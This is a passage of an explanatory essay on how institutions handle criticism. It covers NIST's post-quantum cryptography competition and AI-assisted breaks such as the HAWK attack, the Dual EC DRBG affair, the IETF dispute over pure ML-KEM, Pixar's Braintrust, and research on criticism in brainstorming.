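| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Advanced by NIST to the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
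| Unbroken but not advanced | 20 | 2 | 10% |

In this count, "broken" means that a published attack makes the smallest proposed version of a design easier to break than 128-bit AES. Bernstein used the versions that teams submitted in 2017, ignored later repairs and programming mistakes, and treated every doubtful case as unbroken. He warns that the true failure rates could be much higher. Some of the 33 broken designs may still be secure in larger versions. The 28 designs he counts as advancing correspond to 26 entries on NIST's list, because he split merged candidates into their original parts and left out two that he considered new designs.

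The 48% is less troubling than the 25%, because an open call will attract some weak entries. After a single round of public attack lasting about a year, a quarter of the surviving candidates still had flaws that researchers found within the next five years.

It is also odd that the designs NIST advanced did worse than the ones it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have had less than a 1% chance of producing this result. A simpler calculation gives a higher chance. If 12 of 48 designs are breakable, a random pick of 28 will include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

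Both calculations assume that designs fail independently, and Bernstein points out that they do not. One attack paper accounts for four of the ten failures, and those four designs are related. Two more failures were halves of a single merged candidate. If the four count as one design and the two halves as another, six of the 24 designs NIST advanced failed, compared with two of the 20 it dropped. A random choice would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so the evidence that NIST chose worse than chance is weak, and there is no sign that it chose better.

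If the difference is real, one likely explanation is that NIST preferred fast designs, which may be weaker because they do less work to hide the secret. In the AES competition, NIST judged that Rijndael had an adequate safety margin and that its rival Serpent had a high one, but it chose Rijndael, which was faster in software. Nobody has broken the full AES since, so a preference for speed isn't necessarily a mistake.

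The other explanation is that researchers gain more from breaking a likely future standard than from breaking a design that NIST has already dropped, so flaws in the dropped designs may remain undiscovered. This probably explains at least part of the gap, although attacks on one design often weaken related designs too, whether or not NIST advanced them. Bernstein presents both explanations as hypotheses to test.

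Daniel J. Bernstein was a competitor as well as a critic. He helped design several submissions, including SPHINCS+, which NIST selected, and NTRU Prime, which it did not, and he has sued to obtain NIST's records. His involvement is a good reason to check his choices, which is easy to do because he lists the attack behind every break.

None of the four designs that NIST selected in 2022 is among the 33. The early cuts let many flawed designs through, but the later rounds gave researchers time to find the flaws before anyone had to rely on the designs. Bernstein cautions that any process that rejects designs already known to be broken will look perfect on the day of the selection.

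### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the candidates furthest along in the competition failed in 2022. Rainbow, one of three signature finalists, relied on the difficulty of solving quadratic equations in many variables. While it was still a finalist, Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. NIST did not select Rainbow.

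SIKE, an encryption scheme, relied on the difficulty of finding a secret route between elliptic curves. The idea dated from 2011, and Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in a large experiment on real internet traffic. In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest current version in about ten minutes on one processor core. A later improvement to the attack broke the largest version in 11 seconds.

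SIKE had survived for 11 years, but the attack used a 1997 theorem from an area of geometry that few cryptographers knew. The people who had tried to break SIKE shared this gap in knowledge, so more years of effort from them might not have exposed the weakness. A scheme's survival is good evidence only that it resists the kinds of attack people have tried.

Many of the attackers are also competitors, who have both the skill to find a flaw and a reason to look for one. Any bias they have hardly matters, because anyone can run the attack. Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's designers, and his colleagues broke LUOV, which Beullens had helped design. Beullens later broke Rainbow. The two now belong to the same team in the additional signatures competition.

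### HAWK

Of the nine signature schemes still competing in May 2026, only HAWK relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK hides a simple lattice by transforming it, and an attacker who can undo the transformation can forge signatures. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST advanced HAWK because it performed strongly and needed only whole-number arithmetic. NIST also asked researchers to study the mathematical problem behind it more closely.

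Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who found an additional symmetry in HAWK's lattice could at least halve its bits of security. Halving the bits would reduce an attack of 2¹²⁸ steps to one of 2⁶⁴. They did not find such a symmetry. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a narrower claim, that HAWK as specified had certain extra protections against people who register keys of their own choosing.

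In June 2026 four researchers proposed a much faster attack on HAWK that depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days building the attack with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the proposal was right, doubling the dimension of the lattice should have increased the number of attempts needed about eightfold. In his experiments, a quantity that governs the number of attempts rose about 360-fold. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions and published his result ten days after the original paper. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, accepted that the assumption was invalid, and HAWK stayed in the competition.

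The next published attack worked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, describes how one of the company's researchers and its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. The researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, which nearly ended the work by mistake, but another, reviewing the idea in parallel, found a way to use it.

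| Version of HAWK | Purpose | Earlier estimated cost of attack | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Challenge for attackers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions come from Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Attacking either version would still take far too much computation to be practical, but HAWK-512 is now well below NIST's minimum of 2¹⁴³. The attack on the challenge version now takes about 67 million times less computation, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published code should take under four hours on a 96-core server. The code outputs a key that can sign messages, so anyone with such a server can check the result.

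HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had had time to consider the decision. Doubling the size of the design would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

Cryptographers disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. Ling told NIST's forum that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. Saarinen notes that HAWK's team already knew most of the ingredients. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daniël van Gent says that his own work with Ludo Pulles had been one modest step short. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in the same article that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that choosing the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A human researcher obtained similar results later the same week, though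 knowing that an attack existed may have helped. The fairest reading is probably that people had narrowed the search over several years and the AI finished it quickly. HAWK had about two years of review left, so someone might well have found the flaw in time without AI.

### Cheap attacks and long rounds

The second round of the signature competition lasted 18 months, and NIST expected the third to last about two years (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Rounds are long because the few people who can do this work have many designs to study. NIST could have paid for a search like the one that broke HAWK on all 40 original signature schemes for $4 million, at $100,000 per design.

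There are still reasons to keep the rounds longer than a few weeks. If a scheme survives an attack by an AI model, that is evidence only that it resists that model, and a stronger one may arrive within months. The Hacker News reports that on a July 2026 benchmark, five AI models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes, so even current models differ a good deal in what they find. The attack on HAWK also depended on work van Gent and Pulles did the year before, and researchers spend some of the time in a round developing ideas of that kind.

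Checking an attack can also take longer than finding it. Anthropic's model needed about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Nobody can run that attack in full because it needs an impossible amount of data, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the reasoning before they were confident in it. If AI produces many such attacks that can't be run, designers will have to answer claims that take about four times as long to check as to make.

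AI can also help to answer them, as Saarinen's test in June showed. He thinks conferences will start to require computer-checkable proofs when a paper's main contribution is a proof. For attacks that can be run, a simpler rule would be to require working code that attacks a small version of the design. HAWK's team invited such attacks when it published a challenge version.

It therefore seems sensible to use AI to find the early breaks sooner and to keep the long rounds for what remains. Teams could attack their own designs before submitting them, and NIST could repeat the attacks whenever a team changes its design or a much better model appears. In the main competition, researchers broke 21 of the 69 submissions during the first round. If teams had found even half of those flaws themselves, everyone else would have had more time for the other designs.

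### A standard without a contest

NIST has also adopted cryptography by a weaker process, with bad results. In 2006 it approved four random number generators, which computers use to create secret keys. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the NSA did not publicly explain how it chose them.

The generator is unsafe if anyone knows a number d that links its two points by P = dQ. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the bits of one coordinate of the point sQ, then uses the point sP to make its next secret number. Someone who sees the output can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying by d then gives d(sQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and everything the generator will produce afterwards.

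Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but they could not show that anybody knew d. NIST kept the generator in its standard. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST removed the generator the following year. An outside committee that reviewed the affair urged NIST to use open competitions where appropriate.

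Under competition rules, the suspicion about Dual EC would not have counted as a break, because nobody without d could run the attack. But the generator would have had to outperform its rivals. It was far slower than the other three, and researchers had already found slight patterns in its output. With those faults and two unexplained constants, it would probably have lost. Without a competition, it could stay in the standard until someone proved it unsafe, and its critics faced the same impossible burden of proof as the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger*.

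### Why breaking one design does not stop the rest

A competition can tolerate harsh criticism because it never depends on one design. Eight signature schemes remain after HAWK's withdrawal. If each had a 36% chance of a serious flaw, the rate Bernstein found among the designs NIST advanced in 2019, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all eight would fail would be about 0.03%. But the eight belong to four mathematical families, and related designs often fail together. Even if the designs in each family always failed together, the chance of losing all four families would be only 1.7%, assuming the families failed independently, compared with 36% for a project with a single design.

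Parallel candidates also make false stops much less harmful. Of the 20 unbroken designs that NIST dropped in 2019, 18 were still unbroken when Bernstein made his count, and some of them are probably sound. Rejecting them did little harm to users, who need only a few good standards. The harm falls mainly on the teams, since most of them work for years on something nobody will use. Attackers also have to divide their time, so they may examine each entry poorly if there are too many.

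SIKE's failure did not delay the other encryption schemes. NIST had already selected Kyber, and the fourth round continued with three candidates until NIST chose one of them, HQC, in March 2025. Criticism of HQC continued, and eight days after its selection Connolly (2025), in *Improvements to consider for HQC*, listed protections it lacked and suggested changes. Engineers are still arguing about how to build the selected schemes into internet standards.

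A break usually rules out a particular design but not the broader approach behind it. One of the eight remaining schemes, SQIsign, uses the same branch of mathematics as SIKE, and four others rely on the kind of equations Rainbow used. Ducas thinks HAWK's approach also deserves more research, and says his team can now take the time to understand it properly without the pressure of a competition.

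## Rough consensus and running code in internet standards

After NIST selects a cryptographic scheme, engineers still have to agree on how different computers will use it together. They mostly do this in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical rules and publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"). Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. The IETF doesn't hold votes because it has no members, so there is no way to determine who could vote. The computer scientist Dave Clark gave it a motto in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

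Under rough consensus, a group can go ahead despite an objection that it has properly answered, even if the objector is still unhappy. "Running code" means that working programs count for more than designs on paper.

### Reasons instead of numbers

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) is the fullest account of rough consensus. It offers non-binding advice to working group chairs.

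Resnick imagines a group choosing between two data formats, A and B. When the chair asks whether everyone is OK with A, several people object. Even more object when the chair asks about B. The group seems deadlocked because the chair has asked the wrong question. Every engineering choice has drawbacks, so somebody will always prefer another option. The chair should instead ask whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. If one person finds A ugly and another knows that it cannot hold long messages, the first person can live with A, and the group has one real problem to discuss.

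The group may then change the design or convince the objector that the problem is minor. It may also accept that the flaw is real but decide that fixing it would take too much work, perhaps because many programs already use something similar. If the chair judges that the group understood the objection and weighed it honestly, the chair can declare rough consensus, but must explain the decision to the objector. The chair is the decision owner, but mainly judges whether the group has answered the objection.

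A large majority can lose because participants weigh reasons rather than count supporters. Suppose a hundred people support a protocol, and five warn that it will clog the network because it can't slow down in heavy traffic. If nobody answers their objection, there is no consensus, even if all hundred supporters write in to say the document is ready.

Resnick's opposite case is more controversial. Five experts want to keep a well-tested algorithm, and a sixth prefers a new one that runs especially well on the sixth expert's hardware. The five explain why the new algorithm isn't worth the risk. The sixth then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the old algorithm, because the group has answered the only technical argument and the hundred supporters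 raised no others. Resnick admits that few chairs would find this easy.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, partly because a show of hands looks too much like a vote. The chair should use the hum only to decide where to begin the discussion. Some groups have flipped a coin for the same purpose. Resnick wrote his advice because chairs were increasingly treating the louder hum as the winner.

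He also distinguishes two meanings of "compromise". Engineers who accept a slower processor to save power are making an ordinary trade-off. But people who drop a serious objection because they are tired of arguing have capitulated, and the flaw is still there. Horse-trading is worse, because if two people each stop objecting to the other's proposal, the document ends up with two unanswered flaws. The chair should therefore get an answer to a serious objection even after the person who raised it has left.

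### From draft to RFC

Anyone may post a draft. If a working group adopts it, the group takes over the text and revises it, often for years. The chairs then issue a last call for objections. If they find rough consensus, they send the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members, called area directors, each help oversee a field such as security or routing. The IESG issues another last call, this time to the whole IETF, before the area directors state their positions on the draft.

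According to BTW Media's *The IESG DISCUSS that can stop a standard*, a standard needs at least one "Yes", a "Yes" or "No Objection" from two-thirds of the area directors, and no "DISCUSS". A DISCUSS is a blocking objection. The IESG's *DISCUSS Criteria* (2023) explains that it stops the document until the director who raised it is satisfied, unless the IESG overrides that director. The criteria list acceptable and unacceptable grounds, including these:

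| Grounds for a DISCUSS | Not grounds for a DISCUSS |
|---|---|
| The protocol has a flaw that will stop it working properly | The director prefers a different but equally sound design |
| Programs written from the text probably won't work together | The working group has already dealt with the point |
| Wide use would damage the internet, for example through congestion | The wording or style could be better |
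| The protocol would create serious security holes | The director suspects a problem but will explain it later |
| Substantive last-call comments remain unanswered | The director has a new complaint about unchanged text that he or she reviewed before |

The last entry on the right works like the rule that stops reviewers of a registered report from reopening the approved method.

These limits matter because each of the dozen or so area directors has a veto, and together they could stop a lot of sound work. In practice a DISCUSS starts a negotiation. The IETF's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) tells authors that a DISCUSS is "not a death knell" and that the director may name changes that would remove the objection. The IESG can use an alternative ballot to resolve a deadlock, but it seldom does because the process takes a lot of every director's time.

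A participant who thinks the chairs misjudged consensus can appeal to the responsible area director, then to the IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. Each appeal has a two-month deadline.

### How much code is running

The IETF's formal rules require less running code than the motto suggests. RFC 2026, the 1996 description of the standards process, set up three levels. A protocol could usually become a Proposed Standard, the lowest level, without a working implementation. The middle level required at least two independent implementations that worked together, and the top level also required substantial use. In 2011 RFC 6410 merged the upper two levels into one, which requires wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together.

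Most protocols stay at Proposed Standard, because companies use them without waiting for promotion and authors gain little from applying for it. TLS 1.3, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, was published as a Proposed Standard in 2018. RFC 7942, from 2016, encourages authors to list known implementations in their drafts so that reviewers can take them into account, but the list is optional and editors remove it before publication. Many groups do choose to test code early. Two teams that build from the same text soon find where it is ambiguous, and a rule that requires code only for promotion comes too late to help with that.

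Christian Huitema measured how long the process takes in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (RFC 8963, 2021). The 20 documents in the sample took an average of three years and four months from first draft to publication. Working groups took two years and ten months of this, the IETF-wide last call and IESG review took three to four months, and final editing took about as long. The stage where area directors can block a document was therefore only about a tenth of the total, although fear of a DISCUSS may also slow working groups. The IESG approved one of the post-quantum documents discussed below on June 18, 2026, according to the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2026), and it was published as an RFC in August. That is a little faster than the 2018 average for final editing, but it is only one document.

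### Post-quantum keys for TLS

Before two computers can encrypt a TLS connection, they have to agree on a secret key. Many now use an elliptic-curve method called X25519, which a large quantum computer could break. ML-KEM, NIST's standard version of Kyber, is meant to resist quantum computers. A hybrid combines the two methods, so an attacker has to break both. The dispute was over whether the IETF should also publish instructions for using ML-KEM alone.

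The objectors saw no reason to give up the backup. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, estimates that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. ML-KEM's middle-sized public key is 1,184 bytes, so the backup adds less than 3%. The strongest precedent is SIKE, which Google and Cloudflare combined with X25519 when they tried it on real traffic, so that traffic stayed protected when SIKE was later broken. Attackers can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, so replacing a broken method does not protect messages they have already recorded.

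Supporters answered that some organisations have to follow government rules built around NIST's standards, and that one method is simpler to build and maintain than two. John Mattsson of Ericsson added that some network equipment drops a connection if its first message does not fit in one packet. The smallest ML-KEM key, at 800 bytes, fits. So would a hybrid based on it, at 832 bytes, and Mattsson said he would have argued harder for one if he had seen the need earlier. That hybrid might have satisfied both sides, but the existing running code was a reason to choose ML-KEM alone. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had already shipped it, and a new hybrid would take several more years to reach the long-term version that many systems rely on.

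The chairs of the TLS working group asked in April 2025 whether to adopt the draft. Of the 30 people who responded, 23 were in favour, six were against and one was ambivalent. The chairs declared consensus after two weeks. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who had designed X25519 and counted the broken designs in NIST's competition, objected the same day that the group had not resolved basic flaws in the draft. Paul Wouters, the area director responsible, replied that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM and that a preference for hybrids was not one.

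The two men disagreed about the burden of proof. Wouters thought critics had to show that ML-KEM was weak, while the objectors thought supporters had to justify removing a low-overhead safeguard against weaknesses nobody has found yet. RFC 7282 does not settle this, and more facts about ML-KEM would not have settled it either.

### The appeals

Bernstein waited more than six months for a formal answer on the merits of his complaint. He sent it to the two security area directors in June 2025, in a document that also denied the IETF permission to post modified versions of his complaints. Wouters declined to process it unless Bernstein resubmitted it under the IETF's usual terms. Bernstein then appealed to the IESG, saying that Wouters had refused to "get to the content of the complaint".

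In its response to *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found that Wouters had acted within his discretion, and told Bernstein to file a valid complaint. It agreed with Bernstein on one point, that the filter on his email account was no reason to reject his complaint. After a second appeal, the IESG asked Wouters on October 31 to decide only whether the chairs had properly declared rough consensus. Wouters concluded that they had. He said the identifiers for using ML-KEM alone already existed, along with products that used them, and that an IETF document could at least carry a warning.

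Bernstein later appealed to the IAB, which also turned him down. In a clarification of its ruling, reproduced in Wouters (2026), the board said it had found that the area director's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", though a more precise one followed. It had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion, and it made no finding of bad faith.

### Three last calls

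The draft did not pass its first last call, although most participants supported it. In December 2025 Joseph Salowey (2025), one of the chairs, reported that the largest group wanted to publish it as it stood, many others wanted changes, and a few opposed publication. He and his co-chair found no consensus and sent the draft back for new text on the reasons to prefer a hybrid. This follows Resnick's recommendation, because the group had not yet answered the objection.

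A second last call did not settle the matter, and a third opened in June 2026. In the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026), the chairs asked only whether the group should publish a document on using ML-KEM alone. They said they would stop discussing it if there was no rough consensus this time.

Lee then urged readers of another cryptography mailing list to take part before "the vote" closed. Dukhovni (2026) replied that the document would only explain how to use ML-KEM on its own, for people who chose to. One newcomer thought someone was recruiting people to sway the outcome and admitted to joining in to counter it. The working group also moderated Bernstein's messages during the call. A critic in the same discussion said this was because of a footnote in them, not his arguments.

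On July 19, the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that more people supported publication than opposed it. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses. Salowey answered that the messages were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

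Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision was defensible but the explanation was not, and this seems right. Resnick allows chairs to discount a hundred recruited supporters, but only because those supporters add no new argument. The chairs needed to list the main objections and say how the group had answered each one, which did not require a percentage. Instead, they published a fraction without disclosing their method, which made a judgement about reasons look like a vote that nobody could check.

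The objections improved the document. After the July decision, its author responded to a participant's comment by adding a warning about weak random number generators, citing research on Dual EC. Connolly (2026), in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, marks all three versions of the method "N" in the official registry and explains that "N" means the IETF has made no statement about their suitability. The main hybrid is marked as recommended. Some objectors were still dissatisfied. Tanja Lange, a cryptographer, argued that many readers will take any RFC as an endorsement, whatever letter appears in the registry.

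Connolly also cites formal analyses, including one by Nadim Kobeissi, as evidence that TLS stays secure when ML-KEM replaces the older method. But Kobeissi opposed publication, and Lee cites the same analysis in favour of hybrids. Both uses are fair, because the proof assumes that ML-KEM is secure and the objectors wanted a backup in case it isn't.

By mid-October the document was waiting for an editor. The chairs had asked for publication just under 16 months after the adoption call. Huitema's average of two years and ten months includes time before adoption, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, there is little sign that the dispute made this document unusually slow.

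Later events have not settled who was right. HAWK's designers withdrew it ten days after the chairs' decision, but HAWK relied on a different lattice problem from ML-KEM. In early December another lattice paper from Anthropic caused alarm. *iroh, the NSA and PQC* (dig, 2026), published by the networking company iroh, says that the new attack needs a quantum computer and far too many resources to be usable against the standard versions of ML-KEM. The company is making the hybrid its default anyway. In its simulations, starting a connection took about 134 milliseconds with the hybrid and 107 with X25519 alone. Most of the added time probably comes from ML-KEM's large key, so dropping X25519 would save little.

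### Persistence, hidden power and employers

A common complaint about rough consensus is that the most persistent people win. Resnick reports that participants leave working groups believing that consensus has produced a document full of bad compromises. In principle, repeating an objection adds nothing because the chair counts issues, not messages, but somebody still has to read the messages. Sardar (2026) wrote down both sides' arguments in *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM* so that people could refer to them instead of repeating them. The IAB now refuses to process "egregiously verbose" appeals.

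Supporters can be persistent too. If chairs have a 20% chance of wrongly declaring consensus in each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong declaration in three calls is 49%. The calls in the TLS dispute were not independent, and the text improved between them, so the real effect was probably smaller. Still, supporters who can bring a draft back indefinitely have an advantage over critics, who have to object every time. The promise to drop the draft if the third call failed was a good way to limit that advantage.

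Critics also say that chairs have too much hidden power. Chairs decide which objections the group has answered and whose expertise counts, and the IAB's ruling suggests that appeals examine whether chairs stayed within their discretion more than whether they were right. In the TLS case, Wouters defended the adoption decision to Bernstein in April 2025 and ruled on it that autumn. The IESG replied that he had spoken early to save Bernstein time, and that officials need private discussion to speak freely and change their minds, provided they publish their decisions and reasons. Without someone to judge objections, a group would have to decide by counting supporters, and either side could win by recruiting more people.

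Newcomers are a difficult case for anyone judging consensus. During the third last call, one participant argued that chairs may ignore dozens of people who arrive only to register their opposition. Another replied that IETF policy doesn't rank participants this way. Resnick's advice is more useful than either position. It gives a newcomer's message no weight as a vote, but requires the group to deal with any new technical problem the message contains.

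People formally take part in the IETF as individuals, but their employers often pay for their time, which gives large companies an advantage. Rough consensus offers some protection, because a company gains nothing by sending a hundred employees to repeat one argument. It offers much less protection against a company that pays a few good engineers to write drafts, build the first implementations and answer objections for years, while unpaid critics run out of time.

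## Critics who advise but do not decide

The chairs of an internet working group have to judge when the group has answered an objection. The film studio Pixar avoids that judgement by giving its critics no power to delay a film. Its directors show unfinished films to a group of colleagues known as the Braintrust, listen to their criticism, and decide for themselves what to change.

Most of what outsiders know about the Braintrust comes from Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar and its president for many years. He described it in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *How Pixar Fosters Collective Creativity* (Catmull, 2008), and in his book *Creativity, Inc.*, which is excerpted in *Inside the Pixar Braintrust* (Catmull and Wallace, 2014).

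### Inside a meeting

A Pixar film takes four to five years to make. Before animation starts, the director's team draws the story like a comic strip and edits the drawings together with dialogue and temporary music. The first of these "story reels" are always poor, and the team reworks them many times. The Braintrust watches the film as it stands, then discusses it for about two hours.

In 2008 the Braintrust's members were John Lasseter, Pixar's chief creative officer, and eight directors, plus anyone else the film's leaders wanted. Writers and heads of story joined later, and about 35 people attended one session on *Inside Out*. As Pixar grew, inviting the same people every time stopped working. According to Slack's *Pixar's Ed Catmull on taking risks and checking your ego*, Catmull now calls the Braintrust "the name of a meeting" and not a group of people.

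The timing seems to have changed too. In 2008 Catmull wrote that a director and producer called the group together when they felt they needed help. By 2014 it was meeting every few months for each film. A fixed schedule is probably safer, because directors become so absorbed in a film that they stop seeing its problems and so don't ask for help.

Catmull told the Rotman School of Management that the most powerful people in a meeting had to stay silent for the first 15 minutes so that they didn't set the tone. Film-makers call each comment a "note". In a good note, the critic identifies the cause of a problem and leaves the remedy to the director. In a draft of *Toy Story 3*, for example, the toys at a day-care centre turned against their leader, Lotso, after the hero, Woody, made a speech about Lotso's cruelty. Andrew Stanton, a Pixar director, didn't believe it. He said the toys already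 knew that Lotso was cruel and followed him because he was the most powerful. The writer, Michael Arndt, then realised that Lotso's enforcer had to change sides, and found a reason for him to do so.

In practice, critics sometimes suggest a solution as well as pointing out the problem. Stanton's film *WALL-E* originally ended with the robot WALL-E saving another robot, EVE. Brad Bird told him the audience wanted to see EVE save WALL-E, and Stanton wrote a new ending.

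After the meeting, the producer condenses the comments into a few main points, and the director decides what to do about them. Catmull gives three reasons for letting the director ignore any comment. Critics are blunter when their comments are not orders, directors listen better when they don't have to defend themselves, and the people making the film will probably find a better solution than the Braintrust would. His best evidence comes from Pixar's technical departments, which tried review groups both with and without authority. The groups had some authority at first, and the meetings didn't work. He says the meetings improved dramatically when Pixar took that authority away, but he reports no measurements.

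### When a film still fails

Advice alone did not save *Toy Story 2*, which became a hit after new leaders took over. Pixar first gave the film to people who had never led one, because its experienced leaders were busy with *A Bug's Life*. The story reels were weak and not improving, and the directors and producers were not working well together. When *A Bug's Life* was finished, Lasseter and three colleagues took charge. They had eight months left, and even 18 would have been tight. They kept the central idea, in which Woody must choose between a toy museum and the boy who owns him. They added a scene in which another toy explains that her owner grew up and abandoned her, so the audience could believe that Woody might choose the museum.

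The four who took over were the original core of the Braintrust, so the critics were now making the decisions. Catmull says that when advice isn't enough, Pixar sometimes adds a writer or co-director. It has also repeatedly replaced the director. Of the eight directors he listed as Braintrust members in 2008, Pixar later replaced three: Brad Lewis on *Cars 2*, Brenda Chapman on *Brave* and Bob Peterson on *The Good Dinosaur*. It cancelled *Newt*, which a fourth, Gary Rydstrom, was directing.

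A director can ignore any one note but must keep management's confidence. Lasseter gave notes as a member of the Braintrust and, as chief creative officer, also had a say in which ideas became films, so directors must have given his notes more weight than other members'. Even so, one critic's objection could not stop a film, and management usually gave the director years to fix the film's problems.

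Pixar's success is weak evidence that the Braintrust works. Catmull was describing his own company, and people wanted to hear about its meetings because its films were hits. People are less likely to write books about studios that held similar meetings and failed. Pixar's later record is more mixed. In 2025, *Elio*, which changed directors during production, had the studio's worst opening weekend up to that time. We also can't know whether Pixar was wrong to cancel *Newt*, because the film was never finished.

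### Disagree and commit

After a Braintrust meeting, the critics go back to their own films, but in most organisations critics have to help carry out the decision they argued against. Intel under Andy Grove, and later Amazon, handled this with a rule called "disagree and commit". Grove wanted people to argue freely until someone made a clear decision, and then to support it whether or not they agreed. Amazon's leadership principles require people to challenge a decision that seems wrong, even when that is uncomfortable, and to commit fully once it is final.

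In a letter to shareholders published in 2017, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described his doubts about a show that the company's television studio wanted to make. He explained them to the team, but it still wanted to go ahead. He wrote back at once that he disagreed but would commit to the show, and hoped it would be the most watched thing Amazon had ever made. He noted that the decision would have taken much longer if the team had needed to convince him. Although Bezos was the boss, he acted as an adviser and let the team decide, much as at Pixar.

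The rule gives an argument a clear end and stops the losing side from quietly resisting. But someone who has promised full support may hesitate to report new evidence that the decision was wrong, so the rule needs an exception for facts the decision owner did not have. The rule suits decisions that are easy to reverse, which Bezos has separately argued companies should make quickly.

Since 1971, the US State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel through which diplomats can send messages disagreeing with a policy. The policy planning staff passes each message to senior officials and must send the writer a proper reply, normally within 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals but don't require anyone to change the policy.

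In one of the first such messages, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, and 20 other American officials protested their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood. In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Kabul fell about a month later, well within the time the rules allow for a reply, so even a guaranteed reply can come too late to matter.

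### Does criticism reduce the number of ideas?

Traditional brainstorming rules forbid criticism, on the theory that people who fear it keep their ideas to themselves. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues (2004), in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, tested this with 91 groups of five, mostly women, in the United States and France. Each group had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion. Some groups were told to produce many ideas without criticising them, some to produce many ideas and to debate and even criticise them, and some received no advice. Afterwards, participants listed any further ideas on their own.

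| Instruction | Ideas per group in the session | Total ideas credited to each person |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| Do not criticise | 21.2 | 6.9 |
| Debate and criticise | 23.1 | 7.4 |

Groups told to criticise produced the most ideas, but only slightly more than groups told not to criticise. The difference was not statistically significant for ideas produced during the session. It was significant only for the total, which adds a quarter of the group's ideas to those each person had later. That test probably overstates the certainty, because it treated people in the same group as independent although they shared the group's ideas. Nemeth and colleagues also counted ideas without judging their quality. The safest conclusion is that inviting criticism did not reduce the number of ideas, which is enough to cast doubt on the traditional rule against it.

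The effect of criticism depends on the setting, however. *Cooperative Criticism* reports an experiment with 100 brainstorming sessions among people with a stake in a controversial urban planning project. Encouraging criticism led to more ideas, and more creative ones, in a cooperative setting, but to fewer and less creative ideas in a competitive one. Pixar's directors might find it harder to be candid if they were competing for the same budget.

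How critics speak seems to matter as well. Spencer Harrison and Elizabeth Rouse followed a modern dance group and a team of product designers for *An Inductive Study Of Feedback Interactions Over The Course Of Creative Projects*. They collected 88 feedback conversations over two years, according to *Assessing feedback interactions in a creative setting* (2015), a summary from Boston College. Useful critics began by asking what the makers had already tried and where they were heading. They then waited until the makers admitted they were unsure, and asked questions such as what would happen if everyone looked at the problem differently. Direct advice never really led to big changes. This supports Pixar's preference for diagnosis over remedies, but a big change is not always an improvement, and the study covered only two workplaces.

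### Making ideas and choosing between them

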